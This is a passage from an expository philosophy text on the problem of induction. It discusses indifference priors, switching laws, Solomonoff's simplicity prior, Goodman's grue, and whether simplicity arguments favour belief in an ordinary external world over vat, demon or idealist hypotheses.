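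Suppose that the process will occur 1,000 times and that the switching laws share a prior of 0.01, so that the law for each of the 1,000 possible switching dates gets 0.00001. The stable law also gets 0.01, and the fair coin gets the rest. The table compares the resulting probability of another A with the figures from Huemer's argument and with the figures we get by giving the whole 0.01 to a switch now.

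| As observed so far | Stable law and fair coin only | Add a law that switches now | Spread the switch over 1,000 dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 |

Each new A rules out the law that would have switched just before it. The stable law and the laws with later switching dates all imply that the next outcome is A, so only the law that switches now lowers the probability of another A. After 100 As, that law has about 0.05% of the probability. If the process could go on forever, the priors for the switching dates would have to shrink so that their sum stayed finite. The share for the law that switches now would then tend to zero as the run of As grows, as long as the stable law has some positive prior.

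This restores confidence in the next outcome, but not in all later ones. After 100 As in the example, the probability that the chance will drop before the process ends is still 47%. The calculation also answers only part of Beebee's objection. It shows that the connection is unlikely to end exactly now, but not that an eternal connection explains the past any better than one that will end eventually.

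### Every function from times to chances

The switching laws allow the chance to change only once, but Smithson's other argument allows it to change at any time and in any way. Each way it could behave is a function that assigns a chance between 0 and 1 to every moment. A stable law is one such function, and a law that switches is another. These functions are equally specific, so they satisfy Smithson's symmetry constraint, and he applies indifference to them. Whatever the chance has been up to now, it is then as likely to be below 1/2 at the next moment as above it, so the probability of another A is always 1/2.

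A smaller version with only two possible chances, 0.9 and 0.1, shows how this works. Suppose the process occurs 101 times and the chance can be either value each time. There are 2¹⁰¹ functions, to which we give equal weight. After 100 As, you have learned something about the past, since for each of those 100 occasions it is now 90% probable that the chance was 0.9. But half of the functions that fit any given past assign 0.9 to the last occasion and half assign 0.1, so the probability of a final A is

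$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.9 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.1 = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Spreading the switch over all dates does not solve this problem. That approach worked because a law that can switch only once predicts another A on every occasion except one. If the chance can switch any number of times, then after any past, the next chance is low on as many functions as it is high, and no observation changes this balance. Only two of the 2¹⁰¹ functions are constant, so stable laws begin with practically no weight. Giving all functions equal weight makes the chances at different times independent, just as giving all sequences equal weight made the outcomes independent.

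Huemer could insist that "the chance is stable" is a single alternative that deserves a prior of its own. Equal weights on functions make every sequence of outcomes equally probable, as the fair coin does in his general argument, and even a tiny prior for stable laws would again be enough for learning. So the disagreement is over whether stable laws may have any extra weight. Smithson considers the suggestion that stable laws are a different kind of law from changing ones. He replies that the inductivist still has to say why dividing laws into stable and unstable is better than a division that suits the skeptic.

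A chance that changes from moment to moment needs a separate value for each moment, and if chances depend on the laws and on background conditions, we would normally expect a chance to change only when the conditions do. But this argument for stable laws appeals to simplicity or explanation, and it gives them more weight than indifference does.

### Laws that govern and laws that summarize

Huemer's rule assigns equal weight to chances rather than sequences only if chances explain outcomes. They do if the laws of nature govern events, that is, if they are timeless facts that determine what happens, or how probable it is. Many philosophers, following Hume, think that laws only summarize events. On David Lewis's version, the laws describe patterns in everything that ever happens. The events then explain the patterns, as the parts of a thing explain the whole. The most basic alternatives are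 therefore the possible sequences of events. Huemer's rule gives these equal weight, so the probability of another A returns to 1/2.

Huemer takes this as a reason to reject the Humean view. That may persuade someone who is already sure induction is reasonable, but a skeptic can accept Humean laws and the conclusion that follows from them. Bhogal, in *Induction and the Glue of the World*, develops the worry without relying on the principle of indifference, using an example from Galen Strawson. A computer screen sets the color of each pixel at random ten times a second, and by luck it shows what looks like a film of a woman putting a kettle on. If you know how the screen works, you should not expect to see the kettle boil. In general, if you think a pattern has no explanation, you have little reason to expect it to continue. Bhogal allows for exceptions, and thinks most Humeans would say they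 can explain the regularities we observe.

Governing laws, however, support induction only if they are assigned probabilities before the worlds are. Builes demonstrates this with a universe that consists of a 10 × 10 grid of black and white squares, whose columns represent successive times. The first five columns are identical, each with two black squares at the top and eight white ones below. If every grid is equally probable, the pattern will continue through the last five columns with probability 1/2⁵⁰. Now suppose that each grid whose columns are all identical corresponds to two worlds, one with a law that requires the regularity and one without. The probability rises only to 2/(2⁵⁰ + 1), about twice as high but still negligible.

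Builes gets a better result by dividing the probability among theories of what is possible, and only then among worlds. He considers one theory that allows every grid and another that allows only grids with identical columns. Even if the second theory has a prior of one in a million, five identical columns raise the probability that the pattern will continue to about 0.999999. But this proposal faces the same rival as Huemer's, a theory on which columns must be identical up to the fifth and anything is possible after that. Builes answers that no philosopher has defended a theory on which what is possible changes at an arbitrary point, and that there are arguments against unexplained necessities.

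We can also split this rival into ten theories, on which the columns must be identical up to the first, the second, and so on up to the tenth, and give them equal priors. After five identical columns, only the six theories that required them still have appreciable probability, and on five of those the sixth column must be identical too. The probability that the pattern continues for one more column is therefore about 5/6, though the probability that it lasts to the end is only about 1/6. As an analogue of Smithson's functions, we can count every set of grids as a possible theory of what is possible. If we give each set equal weight, every grid is equally probable again. So Builes also needs his argument against arbitrary necessities.

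Gallow accepts governing chances and asks how much of the principle of indifference can be kept. Going by the chances rules out giving equal weight to complete worlds. It is consistent with giving equal weight to every description of events that leaves out the chances, but this again gives sequences equal weight, which prevents learning.

Giving every sequence of outcomes the same probability also requires a strange certainty. Suppose you think that our process has a stable chance c of producing A, and you give AA, AB, BA and BB a probability of 1/4 each. Your average value for c must then be 1/2, and your average value for c² must be 1/4. Any spread around 1/2 would make the average of c² larger than 1/4, so you must be certain, before any observation, that c is exactly 1/2. If you are instead unsure of c, you can learn from the outcomes you observe.

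Gallow also considers a weaker principle, that we should spread our confidence evenly except where some other requirement of reason forbids it. He does not object to it, but points out that indifference makes no difference if the other requirements already fix the weight of every world. In Huemer's approach, indifference still determines the weight of each possible chance, and the requirement to go by the chances determines how that weight is divided among sequences.

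### Prediction and the external world

So far the outcomes have been things we could observe. If we observe only how things seem to us, the rule of succession applies to those appearances. A brain in a vat that has seemed to see 100 black ravens could use the rule to predict that the next raven it seems to see will look black. If its computer runs in a regular way, the prediction will be right.

To check whether the approach also tells us about the ravens themselves, let w be the chance that a raven is really black and m the chance that its apparent color is its real one. Assume that every raven is either black or white. A raven then looks black either because it is black and you see it correctly, or because it is white and you see it incorrectly. The chance of this is

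$$q = wm + (1-w)(1-m)$$

Both w and m are more basic than your experiences, so we spread probability evenly over the values of each. If w and m are both 0.9, the chance that a raven looks black is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. If both are 0.1, the chance is also 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.82. Every pair of values has a counterpart like this, in which the ravens have the opposite colors and your eyes are wrong as often as they were right. The two pairs have the same prior and the same chance of producing your experience. After 100 ravens that looked black, the probability that the next one will look black is about 98%. The probability that it will be black is still 1/2, and so is the probability that you will see its color correctly.

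If you already trust your senses, so that m is close to 1, the same 100 experiences do support the belief that the next raven will be black. The approach can answer an inductive skeptic who accepts stable laws, but equal weights on the chances behind experience give no reason to trust the senses. To justify that trust, high values of m would need more prior probability than low ones.

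## Giving simpler worlds more weight

We can learn about future outcomes from past ones only if stable laws get extra prior probability. A natural reason to give them more is that they are simpler than laws that change. A simplicity prior gives simpler worlds more probability than complex ones. To build one, we need a measure of a world's complexity and a rule that turns that measure into a probability.

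### Measuring a world by its shortest program

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, compare two numbers of a thousand digits each. The phrase "a thousand 9s in a row" completely describes the first. The second has random digits, and its shortest complete description is about as long as the number itself. ("A random thousand-digit number" is short, but it also fits many other numbers.) The length of the shortest complete description is therefore a plausible measure of complexity.

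The mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov made this exact by requiring the descriptions to be computer programs. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols x is the length of the shortest program that prints it:

$$K(x) = \min_p \{\text{length}(p) : U(p) = x\}$$

Here U is a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer with unlimited memory that can run any program that any other computer can run. We count length in bits. To measure a possible world this way, we have to write out its whole history as a string. If the shortest program that outputs this string on U has length L, the world gets a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so each additional bit halves the weight.

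The weights add up to no more than 1, even if there are infinitely many worlds. Suppose no complete program is the beginning of a longer one, and we toss a fair coin to produce bits, heads for 1 and tails for 0. The tosses will spell out a particular program of L bits with probability 2⁻ᴸ. Because no program begins another, the tosses can spell out at most one program, so the weights are probabilities of mutually exclusive events and cannot total more than 1. They may total less, since some series of tosses never complete a program, but we can divide every weight by the total so that they add up to 1, without changing the ratios between them.

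Regular worlds get more weight because short programs are scarce. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to color a thousand ravens black or white, and a plain list of the colors takes 1,000 bits. Fewer than one coloring in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than this list, because there are too few programs that short. These exceptions have patterns that make a shorter program possible.

### The thousand ravens again

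Schwarz asks why, after seeing 100 black ravens, we should expect all 1,000 to be black rather than the other 900 to be white. An answer he finds attractive is that the first hypothesis is simpler. The difference can be roughly measured by the length of a program that assigns the colors. Compared with a program that colors every raven black, one for "black up to the hundredth, then white" must also contain the number 100, which takes seven bits in binary (1100100). If the other 900 ravens follow no pattern, the program needs those seven bits and 900 more to list the remaining colors.

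| Coloring | Extra bits | Weight compared with all black |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 ravens black | 0 | 1 |
| Black up to the hundredth, then white | about 7 | about 1/128 |
| Black up to the hundredth, then no pattern | about 907 | about 10⁻²⁷³ |

These figures are illustrations. A real program would also need an instruction to change color and a way to mark where the number ends, and the exact lengths would depend on the computer.

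There are about 2⁹⁰⁰ patternless colorings, each with weight 2⁻⁹⁰⁷, so their combined weight is about 1/128. That is no more than the weight of the single coloring in which every later raven is white. Under equal weights, by contrast, there are so many patternless colorings that some of the unseen ravens are practically certain to be white.

The colorings that change to white at a later raven matter more. Suppose that specifying where the change happens always takes ten bits, which is enough for numbers up to 1,023. There are 900 colorings in which the ravens turn white after one of the 100th to 999th ravens, and together they weigh 900/1,024 as much as the all-black coloring. The next raven is then black with a probability of about 99.9%, but the probability that all the ravens are black is only about 53%. If the instruction to change color takes another five bits, the probability that all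 are black rises to about 97%. Under the simplicity prior, the next raven is therefore very likely to be black in both cases, while the probability that the whole flock is black depends on details of the programming language.

The prior does better with general laws than the rule of succession does. Rathmanner and Hutter imagine a million ravens, of which we have seen 1,000, all black. Under a uniform prior over proportions, the probability that all million are black is then 1,001/1,000,001, or about 0.1%. With the weights 2⁻ᴸ, the hypothesis that all ravens are black starts with a positive probability, which approaches 1 as we see more black ravens, provided that all ravens are in fact black. Rathmanner and Hutter leave open whether the probability rises at the right speed.

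### Solomonoff's universal prior

The mathematician Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the theory of program length, was the first to set prior probabilities this way. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, based the probability of a sequence of symbols on the lengths of the inputs that make a universal Turing machine produce it. In the modern version, if x is the sequence you have observed so far, its prior probability is

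$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\text{length}(p)}$$

M(x) is the probability that the computer's output will begin with x if we feed it coin tosses. The sum covers every program whose output begins with x, except those that only add unused bits to a shorter one. The probability that a given symbol comes next is the probability of the sequence with that symbol added, divided by M(x). The shortest program contributes most, so M(x) is roughly 2 to the power of minus K(x).

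We can derive this prior from indifference. Suppose we treat every ten-bit string as a program and give each string the same probability, 1/1,024. A program that needs only four bits leaves six unused, so it accounts for 64 of the strings and gets a probability of 1/16. A seven-bit program accounts for eight strings and gets 1/128. In general, shorter programs get more probability, so equal weights on strings give simpler worlds more weight. Rathmanner and Hutter see this as a fundamental justification for Occam's razor, the maxim that we should prefer simpler explanations.

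Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, doubts that the connection is so deep. We get the same family of priors if we feed the machines tosses of a biased coin, say one that lands heads 60% of the time, even though equally long programs then no longer have equal probabilities. The prior thus seems indifferent only because of one way of writing it down, and Sterkenburg says the same about its apparent preference for short descriptions.

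In Sterkenburg's view, this prior allows learning because it gives some weight to every hypothesis in a very large class. Suppose a forecaster receives a penalty of log₂(1/q) bits each time something happens to which they gave probability q, so that a fifty-fifty guess adds one bit. If their prior gives weight w to the true hypothesis, their total penalty exceeds that of someone who knew the truth from the start by at most log₂(1/w) bits. With a weight of 1/128, the excess is never more than seven bits, however long the process lasts. Equal weights give each coloring of the thousand ravens a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so the limit is 1,000 bits, the same as guessing fifty-fifty on every raven.

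Schwarz points out that the simplicity prior retains a form of indifference. If every world of complexity k must be more probable than any world of complexity k + 1 and less probable than any of complexity k − 1, the probabilities of worlds of complexity k can't vary much. With weights of exactly 2⁻ᴸ, they are equal. This rule applies only to hypotheses that settle everything, so it doesn't make "windy and sunny" as probable as "windy or sunny", though the two seem equally simple. "Windy or sunny" is true in more worlds, so it gets more weight. Schwarz thinks the rule probably also gives the right result in his murder case, since the hypotheses that the gardener did it, that the butler did it and that the cook did it seem equally simple and equally specific.

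The prior gives zero weight to worlds that no program can generate. There are uncountably many of these, and excluding them is how the prior avoids Builes's theorem, which says that the lawful world has probability zero if it is only finitely more probable than each of uncountably many rivals. Rathmanner and Hutter consider the exclusion harmless because the laws of physics as we know them are computable. They add that if any computable method predicts well in an uncomputable world, Solomonoff's does too. The skeptic will not grant the claim about physics before any experience, and Sterkenburg regards the restriction to computable worlds as an assumption that is hard to evaluate.

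Nobody can calculate Solomonoff's prior. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that no computable method can learn every computable pattern. Given any such method, we can construct a sequence by always choosing an outcome to which the method gave a probability of 1/2 or less. The sequence is computable because the method is, yet the method never learns it. People who want to use the prior have to approximate it, for example with ordinary data compression.

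### Two arguments that need no programs

Huemer (2009), in *When Is Parsimony a Virtue?*, discusses two reasons why simpler theories might deserve higher priors, neither of which mentions computers. The first, the bounded-asymmetry argument, starts from the fact that every phenomenon has a simplest theory but no most complex one. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by positing one unseen planet, Neptune. He could have posited two, or three, or 83. Let C₁ be the proposition that the true theory has the lowest degree of complexity, C₂ that it has the next lowest, and so on. Exactly one of these is true, so

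$$P(C_1) + P(C_2) + P(C_3) + \dots = 1$$

The probabilities of infinitely many theories can add up to 1 only if they shrink toward zero, as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on do. Complexity must therefore eventually lower a theory's probability.

The proof doesn't establish the level of complexity at which probability starts to fall. If a theory has a prior of 1/1,000, at most 1,000 theories can be as probable as that, so every theory beyond some level of complexity is less probable. But probability could rise until the millionth degree of complexity and fall only after that. Huemer replies that we would then wonder what was special about the millionth degree. This is a fair question, but it appeals to a dislike of arbitrary peaks, not to the mathematics. The mathematics would also apply if we numbered the theories at random, since the probabilities would have to approach zero along that list too. The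 proof also requires infinitely many alternatives. In a universe with a thousand ravens there are finitely many colorings, so the proof gives no reason to favor "all black" over "black up to the hundredth, then white."

The numerousness argument works with finite sets. Suppose the world is as likely to be simple as complex, and that there are three simple theories and five complex ones. If the theories in each group split half the probability equally, each simple theory gets 1/6 and each complex one 1/10. Complex theories tend to be more numerous because each additional entity or quantity can vary. For example, an unknown relation between two variables could be a straight line, y = A + Bx, or a parabola, y = A + Bx + Cx² with C not zero. If A, B and C can each take ten values, including zero, there are 100 lines and 900 parabolas. If lines and parabolas each get half the probability, a particular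 line is nine times as probable as a particular parabola.

Someone can accept this argument and still think that the world is probably complex. If the simple group in the first example gets only 40% of the probability, each simple theory has a prior of about 13%, and each complex one 12%. The argument also supports only a claim about averages, because a group's share could go mostly to one of its members.

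The argument depends most on how we group the theories. We could ignore the groups and give each of the eight theories a probability of 1/8, as a skeptic with an equal-weight prior does. Carnap also chose a grouping when he preferred structure descriptions to state descriptions. For the ravens, we might group colorings by how many times the color changes from the first raven to the last. Two colorings have no changes (all black and all white) and 1,998 have exactly one. If the groups get equal weight, "all black" is 999 times as probable as "black up to the hundredth, then white." The principle of indifference doesn't require this grouping.

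Huemer himself puts more trust in likelihoods. If your lamp and your computer, the only devices you have on, go off at the same moment, you suspect a power failure rather than a burned-out bulb and a computer crash. Two separate faults could have happened at any two times, whereas a power failure had to affect both devices at once. If you instead come home after six months away and find both off, a power failure is no longer the better guess, because it would have to have begun in the last few hours, whereas the two faults could have happened at any time during the six months. Simplicity seems irrelevant in the second case, which suggests that the simpler explanation was better in the first only because it had the higher likelihood. But a complete world specifies the exact times. The two faults require two times to be specified instead of one, so their disadvantage moves from the likelihood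 to the prior, as it did for the narrow vat hypothesis.

### Grue

All of these arguments assume that we can tell which hypotheses are simple. Nelson Goodman's new riddle of induction casts doubt on this. An object is "grue" if it is green and observed before a certain future date, or blue and not observed before then. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, but they imply different colors for emeralds first observed after the date. Scorzato (2025) says in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* that no solution is widely accepted after seventy years.

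The date in the definition of "grue" does not show that "grue" is more complex than "green," because which word needs a date depends on the language. Suppose a language has the words "grue" and "bleen," where "bleen" is defined like "grue" with the two colors swapped. Its speakers would need a date to define "green," since an object is green if someone observes it before the date and it is grue, or if nobody does and it is bleen. Likewise, in a language that has a single word for "black if among the first hundred, otherwise white," the raven coloring that changes after the hundredth raven takes no extra bits, and "all black" needs the seven bits for the number 100, which reverses the odds of 128 to 1.

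Scorzato describes the most general form of the trick, which works on any theory, however contrived. One defines a new symbol Ξ so that all the theory's assumptions together amount to Ξ = 0. The theory then has one very short assumption. Measuring simplicity by counting kinds of entity doesn't avoid the problem, because one can define a new kind that covers all the others.

### The constant in the theory of program length

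Defenders of program length have a theorem that seems to limit the damage. If U and V are two universal machines, then for every string x

$$K_U(x) \leq K_V(x) + c$$

The constant c is the length of a program that makes U simulate V, so it does not depend on x and hardly matters when x is very long.

Sterkenburg shows that if we fix two machines and consider longer and longer strings, the complexities per symbol become equal, but if we fix a string first and then choose the machines, the two complexities can differ by any amount. Rathmanner and Hutter likewise acknowledge that for any string, some universal machine assigns it a complexity of 1. A seven-bit difference is small compared with the length of a typical imitation program. If c is 100 bits, changing machines could alter the odds between two worlds by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰ or more.

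Besides choosing a machine, we have to choose how to encode possible worlds. *Cognitive Thermometers* (2026), a paper about words such as "all" and "most," gives an example in which the method of encoding such words as binary strings changes which of them count as more complex. Similarly, a coloring that is regular when we list the ravens in the order we saw them could look patternless if we list them by weight.

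Ebtekar and colleagues go further, concluding that every prior is a simplicity prior in some language. Whatever prior you have, you can design a code that gives short descriptions to the worlds you find probable and long ones to the rest. The equal-weight prior on the ravens corresponds to a language in which you must describe each coloring raven by raven, so every coloring takes 1,000 bits. A counter-inductivist could also design a language to match their prior. Advice to prefer simple worlds therefore has no content until someone specifies the language.

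Rathmanner and Hutter reply that the troublesome machines are "pathological," with a bias toward a particular string built into their hardware. They propose to call a machine natural if a short program on some agreed reference machine can imitate it. They admit that there is no agreed reference machine and that choosing the most natural one would be circular. They also reply that the choice of machine has little influence if we feed the machine all of our scientific knowledge before asking for a prediction. This is sensible for a scientist, but someone assigning priors before all experience has no scientific knowledge to feed in.

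A third reply is that the choice of machine stops mattering as evidence accumulates, because different versions of the prior come to agree in the long run. But at any moment some machines predict an immediate change, and Rathmanner and Hutter acknowledge that any short sequence can have any continuation on some machine. Neth (2022) argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that defenders can answer the objection about the choice of machine or the objection that nobody can calculate the prior, but not both at once. The usual answer to the second is to use a computable approximation, but two approximations need not agree even in the long run.

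### A privileged language

Schwarz prefers to say that one language is privileged and that we should measure simplicity in it. One option is that its basic words stand for what David Lewis called perfectly natural properties, the ones that mark real similarities between things. Green things resemble one another in a way that grue things do not, since a grue emerald from before the date is green and one from after it is blue. Schwarz calls this option "daunting" and isn't sure that Lewis's properties are the right ones, but he argues that nearly everyone needs something like it. If it is irrational to conclude from green emeralds that all emeralds are grue, and this is not just a fact about English or human psychology, then something objective must favor "green." A skeptic can deny that the inference is irrational in this objective sense.

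Even someone who accepts a privileged language has to explain why the true world should be simple in it. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) connects this question to Norton, who holds that short descriptions guide us to the truth only if we choose a language in which the truths can be stated briefly. In curve fitting, for example, the equations must suit the facts we want to describe. On this view, a preference for simplicity is a substantive assumption about the subject matter. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) accordingly treats the choice of language as part of that assumption.

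Scorzato tries to use measurement to find the right language. When scientists measure a quantity, they report a central value and an unbroken range of error around it. One can always rewrite a theory as Ξ = 0, but Ξ may not be measurable in this way. Scorzato therefore requires a theory to list the quantities it takes to be directly measurable, and compares only formulations that predict the same measurements with the same precision. The shortest of these determines the theory's complexity. This would exclude many contrived languages, but Scorzato offers it as an account of how scientists choose between theories, and says that asking it to show that their choices will succeed would bring back Hume's problem. The account also depends on what people can measure, which they have to learn from experience.

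## Checking whether simplicity favors an ordinary external world

Giving simpler worlds more prior probability helps against the skeptic only if the ordinary world is simpler than the skeptical worlds that fit your experience. Bertrand Russell argued in 1912 that it is. He granted that life could be a dream in which we create everything that appears to us, but thought that objects independent of us explain our lives more simply. James Beebe quotes him in *Does Skepticism Presuppose Explanationism?* (2017) as an example of the explanationist response to skepticism, on which we may believe in the external world because it best explains our experience.

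Beebe also argues that skeptics already rely on explanation. If you think the animal in a zoo pen is a zebra, the bare possibility that it is a lion doesn't threaten your belief, but the possibility that it is a mule painted with stripes does, because that would explain what you see. This is a good argument against a skeptic who relies on one carefully chosen rival, such as the vat, but it has less force against equal weighting, under which every world counts whether or not it explains anything. If the skeptic grants a simplicity prior, however, the ordinary world has to be simpler, by a large enough margin, than the rivals that your experience doesn't rule out. It need not be the simplest world of all, since an empty world is simpler but your experience rules it out.

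Littlejohn (2014), in *Skeptical Thoughts Concerning Explanationism and Skepticism*, lists the features of experience that explanationists usually want to explain: the experiences of each sense are regular, the senses agree with one another, and things mostly appear where and how we expect. He asks how we have access to these features. A skeptic could say that you only seem to remember a regular past. Cabrera, in *Kevin McCain and Ted Poston’s Best Explanations*, a review of an essay collection, reports an answer from Susanna Rinard, who is herself skeptical of explanationism. Her answer is that your present experience is orderly at a single moment and you at least seem to remember an orderly past, and both facts need explaining even if your memories are false.

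### Vogel's argument from shapes and places

Jonathan Vogel's *Cartesian Skepticism and Inference to the Best Explanation* (1990), which began much of the recent debate, considers a computer world designed to explain experience as well as the ordinary world does. In it, a computer file replaces each ordinary object and causes the same experiences. In the ordinary world, wind from a window moves a sheet of paper on your desk. In the computer world, a wind file activates a paper file, and you seem to feel a breeze and see the paper move. The two worlds have equally many parts and the same pattern of causes, so it is hard to see why the computer world would be more complex.

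Vogel answers that objects in space obey some rules without needing a law of nature, such as the rule that two objects cannot be in the same place at the same time. In the computer world, each file has some other property instead of a location, perhaps a pattern of magnetization on a disk, and two files could share it. Since you never seem to see two objects in one place, the computer world needs an additional law to prevent files from sharing that property.

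Hasan (2018), in *Skepticism and Spatial Objects*, notes that forces between particles may be all that keeps objects apart, in which case the ordinary world also needs a law to keep them apart. Distances are a better example for Vogel. If a tree is 3 meters from a rock and the rock is 4 meters from a pond, the tree cannot be more than 7 meters from the pond. A computer that stores the three distances as separate numbers could store 3, 4 and 20 unless its program has a rule against it.

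But a competent programmer would store each object's position and calculate the distances. The rule would then follow from arithmetic, so no triangle could break it. Hasan makes a similar objection using a demon who has a detailed imaginary space in mind and cannot imagine an impossible triangle in it. Kevin McCain replies on Vogel's behalf that the demon must choose to imagine a space and then stick to that choice, and that the skeptic needs an extra regularity to guarantee this. Hasan answers that the ordinary hypothesis has matching assumptions, since the world could have had a different or less stable spatial arrangement.

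Measuring complexity by program length also suggests a tie. If the computer world has one file for every object in the ordinary world, and each file changes exactly when its object would, the same string of symbols can record either world's history. The computer world takes longer to describe only when we include things that have no counterpart in the ordinary world, such as the machine's power supply or its operators. If we leave those out, Chalmers would say that the files are trees and rocks, so the computer world might not be a skeptical world.

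### From shapes to appearances

Matthew Gifford (2013), in *Skepticism and elegance*, objects that Vogel overlooks the difference between having a property and appearing to have it. A plate's being round does not by itself explain why it looks round. The ordinary world needs laws connecting the plate to your experience, much as the computer world needs laws connecting a file to your experience. Comparing the laws that govern plates with those that govern files is therefore not enough. Gifford adds that if Vogel's strategy did work, it would remove some doubts that ought to remain. McCain defends Vogel against both objections.

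Hasan's own argument partly closes the gap. If straight lines run from the edges of an object through a window to a point, they mark out an image on the window, and geometry alone determines its shape. A disc gives a circle if you face it directly, a line if you see it edge-on, and an ellipse from almost everywhere else. From a moving train, nearby bushes rush past while a barn near the horizon barely seems to move, because a given distance looks shorter when it is farther away. If there are solid objects and you move among them, a single relation accounts for all these images. A computer with a separate rule for each image would need an enormous number of rules.

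This is a strong argument against a computer of that kind, but the skeptic can again suppose a better-programmed one. Video games calculate every image on the screen from a stored model of a three-dimensional scene, using the same few rules of projection throughout. Gifford's gap also remains, because geometry does not explain how an image in the eye becomes a visual experience, but this matters little to the comparison with a brain in a vat. That brain is like yours, so the laws connecting brain states with experiences can be the same in both worlds.

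### Direct and programmed explanations

Laurence BonJour calls an explanation of your experiences "digital" if it combines a representation of a world like ours with an agent or mechanism that produces the experiences you would have if that world were real. One example is the hypothesis that a computer produces your experiences from a model of a scene. In an "analog" explanation, objects produce the experiences more or less directly, as tables and trees do on the ordinary hypothesis.

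Hasan reports that BonJour prefers the direct explanation for two reasons. First, programmed explanations are arbitrary, since there seems to be no basis for preferring one mechanism to another. But having many equally good rivals could help the skeptic. Second, a programmed explanation can fail in more ways. It works only if a world like the one your experiences represent would produce those experiences and the mechanism successfully imitates that world. The direct explanation requires only the first condition. BonJour offers this second reason tentatively, because God could not fail to imitate a world.

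It is also hard to turn this into a difference in probability. Both explanations include the claim that a world like ours would produce your experiences. The ordinary hypothesis adds that such a world exists, and the programmed one adds that a representation and a mechanism exist. The programmed hypothesis does not contain the ordinary one, so we cannot use the rule that adding a claim never raises a probability to determine which is less likely.

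Hasan thinks the deceiver's purpose makes the programmed hypothesis more complex. The demon needs an idea for each object that helps explain your experience, and a lasting intention to deceive you, which has no counterpart in the ordinary world. Skeptics could drop the intention and say the demon's ideas cause your experiences directly. But then they cannot explain why you experience only your surroundings, when the demon is also thinking of atoms and distant galaxies. In the ordinary world, you experience only what affects your sense organs. Michael Bergmann claims that the demon is as good an explanation as the ordinary world, but Lycan (2025) disputes this in *Explanationist Seeking Agreement with Bergmann*.

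One skeptical story does seem to include everything in the ordinary one. Briesen (2008), in *Skepticism, Externalism and Inference to the Best Explanation*, considers a brain that aliens put in a vat five minutes ago, just before the Earth was destroyed. He uses this case because Hilary Putnam argued that words get their meanings partly from contact with things. A lifelong brain in a vat has had no contact with brains, so it could not mean by "brain" what we mean, but a brain that was recently put in the vat still could.

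To explain all of this brain's experiences, we need the whole ordinary story of how it perceived things until five minutes ago, plus a computer to explain what came after. Briesen concludes that the vat story is less probable, because it makes all the assumptions of the ordinary story and one more. Since the two stories must exclude each other, he adds to each the claim that nothing further is needed, and assumes that this claim is no more probable in the vat story. His conclusion depends on that assumption. Suppose the shared part of the two stories has a probability of 0.5, and that, given the shared part, the probability of a recent vat is 0.6. Then the vat story has a probability of 0.3, and the story without a vat has only 0.2. The ordinary story is more probable only if, given the shared part, a recent vat is less likely than not. That condition seems obviously true, but it doesn't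 follow from counting assumptions.

### Experience alone and Reichenbach's cube

Rinard proposes a rival to the ordinary external world that is simpler than vat or demon scenarios. In this idealist world, experiences are the basic things and "laws of experience" govern how one follows another. According to Cabrera, Rinard considers this world simpler because it has fewer things, fewer kinds of things, and no need for laws connecting physical events with experiences. Cabrera thinks the gap in simplicity narrows considerably if only the number of kinds matters, as David Lewis held.

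Hans Reichenbach's cube, a thought experiment from 1938, is about whether to believe in anything beyond the appearances. All of humanity lives inside a huge cube with walls of white cloth. Birds fly outside, and the sun casts their shadows on the ceiling. A ghost has set up mirrors that cast a second set of shadows on one wall. Nobody can get near the walls or hear the birds. Someone with a telescope notices that the shadows come in pairs. When a shadow on the ceiling wags its tail, so does its partner on the wall, and if one loses its tail in a fight, the other does at the same moment. The observer concludes that a single bird outside the cube causes each pair of shadows.

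If the shadows were unrelated, such coincidences would be extremely improbable. But Reichenbach imagined a critic who says that nothing exists outside the cube and that a law of nature links each shadow on the ceiling to its partner on the wall. This law predicts the same pairs as the birds do, so the shadows cannot favor either theory. Sober (2011), in *Reichenbach's cubical universe and the problem of the external world*, argues that Reichenbach begins with likelihoods but then endorses a different argument that involves prior probabilities. Reichenbach answers the critic that whenever people inside the cube have seen spots change together in this way, some third object was casting both. An external-world skeptic will not accept the analogous answer, because the people in the cube have compared shadows with the things that cast them, but nobody has compared experiences with things beyond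 experience.

Bradley tries to justify the inference without relying on past shadows. He does not claim that all correlated events have a common cause, because British bread prices and the sea level in Venice have both risen for centuries without one. He claims only that we should prefer a single cause, and derives this from Huemer's two arguments for simplicity:

- **Bounded asymmetry.** The number of things outside the cube could be 0, 1, 2 and so on without limit, so one thing is more probable than two.
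- **Numerousness.** Suppose "one thing" and "two things" each have probability 1/2, and that each thing is either alive or not. Then "one living thing" gets 1/4 and "two living things" only 1/8, because there are four ways for two things to be alive or not.

According to Bradley, the shadows' matching movements matter because a single bird could not easily cast one shadow that moves in a circle and another that moves in a straight line. The argument does not rely on the match being especially improbable, since any other exact pair of paths would be just as improbable.

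However, the series starts with zero things outside the cube. If one thing is more probable than two, then zero should be more probable than one, which favors the critic. The same reasoning favors Rinard's idealist world. To prefer the bird hypothesis, we have to consider how complex the laws are as well as how many things there are.

Suppose you light a candle, leave the room, and come back an hour later to find a stub. An idealist's law of experience would have to imply that you see a stub, although you had no experiences of the candle while you were away. The obvious law would derive this from how fast the wax would have burned if there had been a candle, and from where you would have been standing. That law contains a description of the physical world, so the idealist's theory has fewer objects but no simpler laws.

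If we measure complexity by program length, a world containing only your experiences could be more complex than an ordinary physical world. Unless someone finds a shorter law that generates your experiences, the program for the experience-only world would calculate a physical world and then select the part you perceive, while the program for the physical world needs no instructions for selecting. But the physical world may not have this advantage after all, because the ordinary hypothesis predicts your experiences only if we also specify which person you are.

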